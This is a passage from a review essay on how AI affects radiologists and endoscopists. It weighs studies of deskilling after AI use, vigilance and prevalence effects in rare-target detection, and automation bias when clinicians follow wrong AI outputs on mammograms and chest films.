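*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the role of human judgement, lists a further objection that the study's secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the endoscopists had lost skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. That fall is proportionally as large as the one in the main measure, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas did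 not fall, but these are mostly large, and an endoscopist who had lost a little skill would probably miss smaller ones first.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused without the AI. In a published letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) instead propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. That may be so, but nobody measured whether those other tasks improved. In their reply, the Polish team described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect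 is real.

### Later studies of colonoscopy without AI

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, took the AI away completely. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before AI, with it and after its removal. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with a modest loss but not with one as large as the Polish odds ratio of 0.69, if the two measures are comparable.

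Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone, which would also match the CT rereads. If they are right, a radiologist who divides the week between a hospital with AI and one without it would permanently be in the same position as the Polish endoscopists. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may have largely ignored the AI, since they detected no more with it than without it, and so were unlikely to become dependent on it.

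A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the idea that deskilling lasts only while people keep using AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not decline, even though the centre kept using AI in the other rooms. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. However, the experience they gained over three years could have hidden some deskilling. The study team also included developers of the AI system, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal. The editorial is less reliable on the Polish study, because it attributes the decline there especially to less experienced endoscopists,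 and that study included none.

In the Japanese data, endoscopists also found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double that in the rooms with AI. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) proposes that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. But an invasive cancer is usually hard to miss, with or without AI, so the rooms without AI more likely had sicker patients, despite the researchers' efforts to match the groups. If so, the reassuring detection rate in those rooms is partly due to the patients.

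### Trainees

Some evidence suggests that trainees do better with AI. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues had eight radiology residents score the severity of disease on 150 chest films without AI, with AI on request, and with AI built into the task. AI support reduced their errors and raised the agreement between them by 22 percent. But the residents made these gains with the AI's help, and someone would have to test them later without it to find out whether they learned anything.

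The Norwegian colonoscopy study compared the performance of seven less experienced endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. They found polyps in 31.9 percent of examinations before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after it was removed. The last phase included older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom the endoscopists found fewer polyps. After adjustment for such differences, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03), so the apparent retention of more than half the gain probably reflects the change in patients. The result is not strong evidence that AI did no harm, because the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and trainees might be expected to improve in that time. The endoscopists may have already levelled off, as other research on colonoscopy training suggests, or they may have learned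 less because they used AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations after AI was removed, which is too few to settle the question.

The claim that AI blocks learning rests mostly on argument. Natali and colleagues reason that trainees become experts by working through progressively harder cases, and that they miss this experience if the AI keeps supplying the answer. This is plausible, but Natali and colleagues say that conclusive evidence is lacking, and the 22 papers in their systematic review are interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. A journal editorial on colonoscopy, described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warns that AI could be a crutch that hides a trainee's weakness until somebody takes the AI away.

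Professional bodies have begun to respond. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that an editorial from the world ultrasound federation, WFUMB, calls for curricula that teach about AI while preserving unaided scanning and interpretation. In the correspondence on the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov ask for regular sessions with the AI off and structured tests of competence, and van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane tells residents to form their own reading before they open the AI's output and to write a line each time they disagree with it. Rodman told the New York Times that some medical schools have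 considered banning AI in the first years of training.

None of these proposals is based on a trial, and Mori told Scientific American that there is no established remedy for deskilling. Reading each film before seeing the AI's result is probably the best option for trainees, because it makes them search every film themselves. But it saves no reading time, so a busy department will be tempted to drop it.

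### The missing study on chest films

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that takes AI away from radiologists who have used it on chest films and measures how well they read alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched the medical literature up to August 2026 for studies of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. The review discusses one study of how doctors perform without AI after being exposed to it, the Polish study, and classes its result as a signal that needs testing. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a case study at a Swedish hospital, leaves open whether deskilling will occur and how far it will go.

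The CT result does not carry over directly to chest films. Most of it came from nodules of 5 mm or less, which are usually invisible on a chest film. A CT scan also has far more images to search, often hundreds, so AI saves radiologists more searching there, and they have more of a search habit to lose. A smaller dip on chest films is therefore a reasonable guess, at least where radiologists still read every film themselves, but a much less safe one where they correct AI drafts.

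Skill at reading chest films may also be declining for reasons unrelated to AI. Kay Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, observes that CT and MRI reduced the emphasis on some of the skills needed for conventional X-rays. Researchers who only compared radiologists before and after AI could wrongly attribute this older trend to the software.

### A test that would isolate deskilling

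Budzyń and colleagues suggest randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it. But if deskilling lasts, doctors who start with AI will still be less skilled during the period without it, and the trial will understate the harm. It would be better to assign each radiologist at random to work either with or without AI for the whole trial.

Two groups of radiologists would first read a set of chest films without AI. One group would then use AI in its daily work for a year or two, while the other read a similar number and mix of films without it. The AI group would then stop using it, and both groups would take a test without AI on the next working day, after two weeks and after three months. The effect of AI at each test is the AI group's change since the start minus the other group's change. This removes whatever affects both groups alike,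 such as a busier winter, practice with the test or the general shift towards CT.

Each test needs new films, so that nobody can remember the answers, and the sets should be equally difficult and given to different radiologists in different orders. The reference standard should come from CT scans or later follow-up, because a panel looking at the same films could make the same mistakes as the readers. For each film, the radiologist would decide whether to report a finding and rate how suspicious it looks. The ratings give an AUC, which would stay the same if only the radiologist's threshold for reporting a finding had changed. If the AUC falls but recovers within two weeks, search habits are the likely cause, and eye tracking could confirm this. An AUC that is still low after three months of ordinary unaided reading would be good evidence of lost skill.

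People try harder when they know they are being tested, so the researchers could, with the radiologists' consent, mix some of the test films, unmarked, into the normal queue. They should also record reading times, since the Polish study had no equivalent measure.

The number of radiologists matters more than the number of films. Suppose each test includes 100 films with cancer, radiologists start with a sensitivity of 80 percent, and the trial should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of five percentage points. Chance alone gives the change in one radiologist's score a variance of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0032. If the true changes also differ between radiologists, with a standard deviation of five points, that adds 0.0025. The usual formula for comparing two groups then gives

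n = 2 × 7.84 × (0.0032 + 0.0025) / 0.05² ≈ 36 radiologists per group,

where 7.84 is the standard constant for this power and a 5 percent significance level. Even with an unlimited supply of films, each group would still need 16. The CT study had three radiologists in all.

Trainees need a separate trial in which new residents are randomly assigned to learn with or without AI, and all are tested without it at the end of each year. Patients could still benefit from the AI, because the supervising radiologist could consult it after the resident finishes the report.

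## Vigilance when findings and AI errors are rare

A radiologist who has lost no skill can still miss a cancer through inattention, and Bainbridge thought this likely in anyone who watches a system that seldom fails. Three separate problems are easy to confuse here. The vigilance decrement is a decline in the detection of rare signals over time, and it can appear within half an hour. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare, however long the session has lasted. Fatigue builds up over a long shift and affects the detection of common findings as well as rare ones. A short break might reverse the vigilance decrement, but it does not remove the prevalence effect and probably does little for fatigue late in a night shift.

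### How often the AI misses a cancer

In the earlier example of 10,000 chest films, 1 percent of patients have cancer and the AI finds 90 percent of the cancers. It therefore misses a cancer on one film in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.10). A radiologist who reads 100 films a day gets one such film every ten working days on average. If the misses fall at random, the radiologist has about a one in seven chance of getting none in any 20 working days.

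| AI sensitivity | Cancers missed per 10,000 films | Working days between misses |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |

As Bainbridge would have predicted, a better AI gives the radiologist less practice at catching its misses. But fewer patients then depend on the radiologist to catch them. In the example, the radiologist misses 20 cancers when reading alone, whereas only one would be missed with the 99 percent AI, even if nobody caught its error.

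The radiologist dismisses about ten of the AI's false alarms a day, or 99 for every cancer the AI misses. Almost all of the radiologist's practice in correcting the AI therefore comes from dismissing its marks.

Cancer is also rarer on the films that the AI leaves unmarked, at about 0.1 percent, a ninth of the rate across all films. These figures count only cancer, so an AI that looks for several findings will miss something more often than they suggest.

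### Poorer discrimination or a stricter threshold

Signal detection theory, which supplied the measure d′ in the discussion of deskilling, assumes that every film arouses some level of suspicion in the reader. Films with cancer arouse more on average, but the bell curves for films with and without cancer overlap. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′, and the position of the decision threshold is

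c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(false-alarm rate)],

where 0 lies midway between the curves and a higher number means a stricter reader. A radiologist who drops from 80 of the 100 cancers to 70 could have changed in at least three ways.

| What has changed | Cancers found | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80 | 495 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Stricter threshold | 70 | 246 | 2.49 | 0.72 |
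| Poorer discrimination | 70 | 913 | 1.85 | 0.40 |
| One film in eight passed without a look | 70 | 433 | 2.23 | 0.59 |

A stricter threshold misses ten more cancers but spares 249 healthy patients a false alarm, while poorer discrimination has no such benefit. Lapses of attention look like a mixture of the two, so they are hard to identify from the counts alone. Time on watch, rarity and tiredness could each produce any of these patterns.

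### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers on long patrols missed more submarines the longer they watched, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. His experiments were Bainbridge's source for the half-hour limit. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the set-up. A pointer moved round a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second, and 12 times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, which the observer had to report. The skips made up one movement in 100, the same as the prevalence of cancer in the example.

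Observers' detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then more gradually, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. A half-hour break restored it completely. A telephone message urging the observers to try harder also improved detection sharply, but warning them of a supposed danger period had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about whether people on a long watch become worse at detecting signals or just less willing to report them. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes two teams who published opposite answers in 1963. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of discrimination in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern vigilance tasks produce hardly any false alarms. If observers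 become stricter about what they report, their hits fall but their false alarms barely can, so the calculation wrongly shows a drop in d′, the measure of discrimination.

The review's more useful finding for chest films comes from Donald Broadbent, who concluded from the literature in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch when the signal stays in view. Mackworth's observers had about a second to notice each skip, whereas a nodule stays on the screen until the radiologist closes the film.

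### Rare targets in the laboratory

People often miss rare targets even when the targets stay in view. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search displays for a target, with no time limit. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Most of this effect occurs because people require stronger evidence before they report a rare target, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*. People also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

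A recent experiment suggests that lapses of attention play a larger part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 times for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. The target appeared in 10 percent of displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10 percent group. The participants were members of the public doing a dull online task for £12, so radiologists' minds may well wander less. If their minds do wander, asking them to lower their threshold will not help much.

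Cancers that the AI misses are rarer than the targets in either experiment. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Cancers that the AI misses appear on 0.1 percent of unmarked films, so they fall into the second group. The comparison probably overstates how many of them radiologists would miss, because each rare item in the game was a type of object that players hardly ever saw, whereas radiologists often see nodules on other films.

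### Radiologists and chest films

The evidence from radiologists reading chest films is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite. In an experiment with 14 readers and five levels of prevalence, David Gur and colleagues found no detectable effect of prevalence on the AUC. The AUC cannot show whether readers changed their thresholds, so Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, reexamined the readers' confidence ratings for lung nodules, pneumothorax and interstitial disease, which affects the tissue between the air sacs. When disease was rarer, readers were on average more confident that it was present, whether or not it was, which is the reverse of what Wolfe's volunteers did.

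Feedback may be part of the explanation. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback affects whether rarity raises or lowers people's threshold for reporting a target. Experiments that give immediate feedback may therefore not predict what radiologists will do when they work without it.

Other researchers changed only what radiologists expected. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011) had 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest films twice. Fifteen of the films were abnormal, and before most of the readings the researchers told the radiologists that 9, 15 or 22 were. Accuracy did not change significantly, but the radiologists looked longer and at more points when they expected more disease. In this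 experiment and a similar one, radiologists spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on a normal film at the lowest stated prevalence and 17 to 18 seconds at the highest, according to *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*. They could halve their search time without a measurable loss of accuracy, which is reassuring, but 30 films make a small test, and even the lowest stated prevalence was 30 percent, so the radiologists still expected to find a lot of disease.

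*Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* reports an experiment with 33 radiologists and 47 chest films, in which radiologists raised more false alarms when they expected disease to be more common. Ten of them read the films twice, told once that the films came from visa applicants and once that they came from people with previous cancer. Their median specificity was 70 percent for the supposed visa applicants and 54 percent for the supposed cancer patients. Sensitivity did not differ significantly, but only ten of the films showed a nodule, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain.

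Comparisons between studies can also mislead. Kundel (2000), in *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability*, surveyed 12 studies of lung cancer detection on chest films and found that d′ was 3.9 where cancer was rarest and 1.4 where it was most common. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that radiologists discriminate much better when cancer is rare. Kundel proposes that the difference comes from the formula for d′, which assumes bell curves of equal width. If the curve for cancer films is wider, a stricter threshold raises d′ without improving discrimination.

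### Hidden test cases in a breast clinic

The strongest evidence that rarity makes radiologists miss cancers comes from mammography. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed at about 1 percent of cases. None of the 14 radiologists reported noticing the added cases. Six of them later read all 100 in a laboratory, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, so those seven were not especially hard to see.

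The false-alarm rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, not a significant difference. If the radiologists had changed only their threshold, the clinic's rate should have been about 10 percent. They may therefore also have discriminated less well in the clinic, though ten false alarms are too few to be sure.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think a patient is real. But radiologists also know that a false alarm in the laboratory sends nobody for a needless biopsy, which makes it easier to report anything suspicious. This probably explains some of the gap between 12 and 30 percent. Either explanation, prevalence or harmless false alarms, is a reason to distrust test sets in which half the films show cancer.

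### A million women screened in England

A much larger randomised trial, at 46 centres in England's breast screening programme, tested the effect of time on watch. Two experts read each woman's mammograms, and the second read each batch either in the same order as the first or in reverse. If experts become less vigilant towards the end of a batch, reversing the order should help, because no woman's mammograms are then read last by both. Reversing the order made no difference to the cancers detected, but the median batch held only 35 women, so the experts' vigilance had little time to decline.

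Experts often read several batches in a row. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's time stamps to follow 360 experts as they read mammograms from up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. The data covered just over a million women, of whom 0.82 percent had a cancer detected at screening. As a session went on, the share of women whom the experts wanted to recall for more tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent, and the average time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. The experts' ability to distinguish women with cancer from those without held steady, but their threshold for recall became stricter. The same pattern appeared whichever order they read in, so it did not come from easier cases at the end of each batch.

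Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant vigilance decrement, and contrast this with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women that found a small but significant one. The two results are similar, however. In the English study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five additional women (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 women, this compounds to a fall of about 4 percent, with an interval from an 11 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. The Norwegian radiologists detected 5 percent fewer cancers over their first 100 cases. Both studies are therefore consistent with a small loss, and the English one is hard to reconcile with a decline as steep as Mackworth's 10 percent in half an hour. An expert reads images from about 30 women in that time, and even the lower end of the interval implies a fall of less than 4 percent over that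 many women.

The Norwegian radiologists detected fewer cancers but also made fewer false recalls, about 50 fewer for every one fewer cancer detected. They seem more likely to have applied a stricter threshold for recall than to have seen less well or paid less attention, although they may also have put difficult cases aside for later.

### Long shifts

The English experts chose their own breaks, and the analysis followed them between breaks rather than to the end of a night on call, so it did not measure the effect of shift length. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study in which ten residents read 8,062 images while working more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies between their preliminary reports and the final ones rose from 1 percent earlier in the shift to 2 percent in the last two hours. In a second study, of 2.9 million examinations, major discrepancies were more common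 on longer and busier shifts, and later in a shift.

This is better evidence of harm than anything from the breast screening studies on time on watch. But a discrepancy can be a missed finding or a false alarm, so we cannot tell from the totals whether tired radiologists become worse at telling abnormal films from normal ones or change their threshold for reporting a finding. AI could help because its accuracy does not fall during a long shift, but tired radiologists are also the most tempted to accept its answer without looking at the film.

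### Whether checking an AI reader is a vigilance task

There is a good case that checking chest films differs from the monitoring Bainbridge described. A control-room operator can watch a dial for an hour without doing anything, whereas a radiologist has to make a decision about every film. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues add that readers of mammograms set their own pace, choose their breaks and care about finding disease, all of which may protect them from lapses in vigilance. In a study they cite, 22 airport baggage screeners showed little decline over time when bags came at a low or medium rate, but did decline at a high rate. A hospital that sets a quota of films per hour because the AI saves time could therefore remove some of this protection.

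However, having to decide about every film does not protect a radiologist against the prevalence effect. Volunteers in laboratory searches miss rare targets even when each display stays up until they reject it. If the radiologist reads with the AI's marks on the screen, reading the unmarked films is a search for very rare targets, and the results from Wolfe and Evans are more relevant than Mackworth's.

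Approving draft reports is closer to watching a dial. An unaided radiologist must write or dictate something about each film, but a draft that describes a normal chest needs only a signature. In the example, if the AI's drafts contained the same errors as its marks, about 89 of the day's 100 films would arrive with a draft that mentions no cancer. A radiologist who signed all of those drafts without looking at the films would miss a cancer once every ten working days. The psychologists Jerison and Pickett proposed in 1963 that observers on a long watch keep deciding whether to pay attention to the display, and radiologists face much the same choice with drafts.

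Reading times cannot show how often radiologists choose not to look. AI drafts may save time partly by shortening the search, but a shorter search need not be careless. The English experts sped up by a quarter during a session without discriminating any worse, and Reed's radiologists halved their time on normal films with no measurable loss. Eye tracking is more informative, especially on films the AI misreads, where it bears on whether radiologists catch the error.

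Bainbridge's half-hour limit therefore applies poorly to radiologists who search each film themselves. It may apply better to those who approve drafts in bulk, but the mammography results don't show whether it does, because those experts had no drafts to approve.

### Making rare cancers less rare

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most remedies for the prevalence effect failed in the laboratory. One that seemed to help was a burst of practice with many targets and full feedback before the real search. Some evidence suggests that it is useful in airports, but its developers had not been able to try it in radiology.

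Another approach is to add fake targets to the real work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment that tried this in simulated breast screening. People found more targets, but mostly because they became more willing to report one. False alarms almost tripled, and people got no better at telling targets from non-targets.

A hospital with an AI reader could target the extra cases more precisely by using old films on which the AI missed a cancer that later became apparent. The radiologist in the example sees about 446 unmarked films a week, and one film every two weeks shows a cancer. Adding four old films a week would raise the prevalence to about 1 percent. Wolfe's volunteers still missed 30 percent of targets at that prevalence, so this might not improve detection much. But it would give radiologists feedback on a mistake they otherwise rarely learn about. After a year,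 the hospital would also have about 200 results showing how often its radiologists catch a cancer that the AI has missed.

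## Whether radiologists catch the AI's mistakes

The plant operators Bainbridge described had to take over when the automation failed. A radiologist has no controls to take over, so recovering from an AI's mistake means noticing that the AI is wrong about a film, then reaching the right diagnosis and acting on it. If the same fault could have affected earlier films, the department also has to find those patients.

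Radiologists who read a case correctly may still follow the AI's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which breast-imaging residents saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. Even when they had put a case in the correct diagnostic category, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4 percent of the time.

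The difficulty of recovery also depends on the type of failure. The AI may miss a nodule on one film. It may make the same error on many films, often after a software update or a change of scanner. Or it may stop working altogether, which everybody notices. Most experiments concern single errors, like the missed nodule.

### False alarms and false silence

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. It can lead a radiologist to order a CT scan because the AI marked a harmless shadow, or to miss a cancer because the AI marked nothing. Radiologists also ignore correct AI advice, which is a separate problem. Missing a cancer that the AI also missed doesn't prove bias, because the radiologist might have missed it anyway. Researchers therefore need to know how radiologists read the same films without AI.

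In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues compared readers with and without an older generation of mammography software. On cancers that the software had missed, readers who used it indicated cancer 21 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for a separate group without it. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a sham AI product. As Sánchez describes, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. These differences probably overstate the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the higher figures. By 2024, five radiology societies had noted in *Developing,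 Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that recent studies cast doubt on whether humans and AI reliably catch each other's errors.

Later work suggests that radiologists may defer to any earlier opinion, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists gave second readings for 220 women after either an AI or another radiologist gave the first. The odds that they overturned a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The AI's errors may have been easier to spot, or the radiologists may have been more reluctant to contradict a colleague.

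### Ten breast-screening readers and an AI that was often wrong

The most detailed recent evidence comes from mammography. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI reader. The AI was right on 32 cases, missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in 14. The team published the full study in *Radiology* in July 2026.

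| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy women with an AI false alarm | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader found ten without the AI and five or six with it, a fall of 32 percentage points. On films where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers did better with the AI than without it.

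This asymmetry may arise partly because a mark, like a wrong sentence in a draft report, is easier to check than an omission. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a separate eye-tracking study in which radiologists using AI spent more time looking at the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast.

But the readers were not especially good at resisting false alarms. With the AI on, they corrected about 39 percent of its false alarms and about 39 percent of its misses. The two results look so different when compared with the readers' performance alone, which was good on the cancers the AI missed and very poor on the healthy women it flagged. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that the readers maintained good specificity. That is too favorable, because the median reader still wanted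 to recall about six in ten of these healthy women.

Some of the improvement may even have come from following the AI. The software displayed a mark whenever its suspicion score reached 10 out of 100, so many marks may have had low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false positive when working alone. Only two did when shown the AI's three marks, which had scores of 35, 35 and 10 percent. The study counts those marks as a false alarm, but a reader could easily have taken such low scores as reassurance.

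The readers may also have become stricter overall, which would explain why, with AI, they recalled fewer of the women whose cancers it had missed and fewer of the healthy women. On the bell-curve scale used for d′, recalls fell by 0.83 for the missed cancers and 0.53 for the healthy women. If only the readers' threshold had changed, the two falls should have been about equal. This rough calculation, from medians on 14 cases each, suggests that the AI's failure to flag those cancers may account for only part of the loss. Everyone read without AI first, so the second reading could also have differed for reasons unrelated to the AI.

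On cancers the AI had missed, eye tracking recorded 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort that caused readers to miss cancers, but 6 percent fewer fixations per second hardly seems enough to halve the number of cancers found. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it, and a reminder to search the whole image would not help them much.

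The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases (47 percent), including misses on 23 percent of all cases. In seven studies of real screening mammograms covered by *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, AI missed a cancer on a pooled 0.02 to 0.12 percent of examinations, depending on its threshold. Misses were therefore at least 190 times as common in the experiment.

Researchers need to include many AI errors to measure how readers respond to them, but this makes the total harm look far larger than it would be in a clinic. If the same percentages held for the earlier example of 10,000 chest films, the radiologist would find four of the ten cancers that the AI missed, instead of seven. The AI could make up for those three by helping the radiologist find three of the other cancers.

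The high error rate could also have changed how the readers behaved, though the direction is unclear. Readers who noticed that the AI was often wrong would have trusted it less than they would trust a product that had worked well for them for a year, so the loss on each missed cancer could be worse in practice. However, these readers had little experience with AI and might learn its weaknesses with time.

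### Wrong AI results on chest films

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports the main experiment on chest films. Six radiologists read the same 90 films four times between September 2020 and January 2022 and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. For the last three readings, the radiologists saw results they believed came from different AI programs. The researchers had written the results themselves and made 12 of them wrong, with four missed cancers and eight false alarms.

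In one reading, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. In the last, they said the result would stay, and the supposed AI also drew a box around anything it labeled abnormal.

| Reading | Cancers missed when the AI missed them | CT scans requested when the AI raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
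| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The rate of missed cancers rose by 18 to 30 percentage points, similar to the rise in mammography. False alarms also misled the chest-film readers, whereas the mammography readers did better on them. The display may explain the difference. In two of the three AI readings, the radiologists saw only the word "Abnormal", with no location to inspect and no score to suggest that the reading was uncertain. Requesting a CT scan may also have felt like the cautious choice.

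Experience also affects how readers respond to the AI's false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test with nine readers of brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable, but only 7 when the AI raised false alarms. Very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable in both cases.

Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story, which left five. The figures for missed cancers come from only 20 readings per condition, and the confidence interval for the lowest AI figure runs from 9.4 to 39.6 percent. All six participants are also co-authors of the paper, though they learned its real purpose only after finishing the readings. The increase in errors is still large enough to take seriously. The comparisons between the three AI displays are weaker because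 the boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read every film three times.

Bernstein and colleagues think the effect would be larger in practice, partly because they chose films that the radiologists were likely to read correctly without AI. But that choice could also have exaggerated the effect. Radiologists who miss almost none of the four cancers when working alone could be misled on nearly all of them by a wrong result, whereas the cancers that AI misses in practice probably include many that radiologists would also miss. The mammography eye-tracking results have no chest-film equivalent yet. The main analysis in the pilot study described earlier, *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display*, covered only films on which the marks were correct.

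### Explanations that persuade

An explanation ought to help a radiologist catch errors by showing where the AI went wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Some early experiments, such as the one in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, could not detect the second effect because they gave doctors only correct advice.

In 2022, 220 American doctors, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest films with simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two of the films. Some doctors saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice, and others saw a typical film of the suggested disease. When the advice was correct, accuracy was 92.8 percent with boxes and 85.3 percent with typical films. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6 percent with boxes and 26.1 percent with typical films, a difference that could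 easily be chance. Boxes also led doctors to agree with the AI more readily, whether or not it was right. No doctors diagnosed the films without AI advice, so it is unclear how many of the errors the wrong advice caused.

Researchers have since studied language models, which can generate fluent arguments for a diagnosis. In August 2026 Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul published an experiment in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, the readers received suggestions from either GPT-5 or the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 was given radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76 percent of the time, while GPT-4o was given the images themselves and was right 27 percent.

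Better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model misdiagnosed a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura as a synovial sarcoma and described the CT findings persuasively. Four of five readers accepted the error. More expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54).

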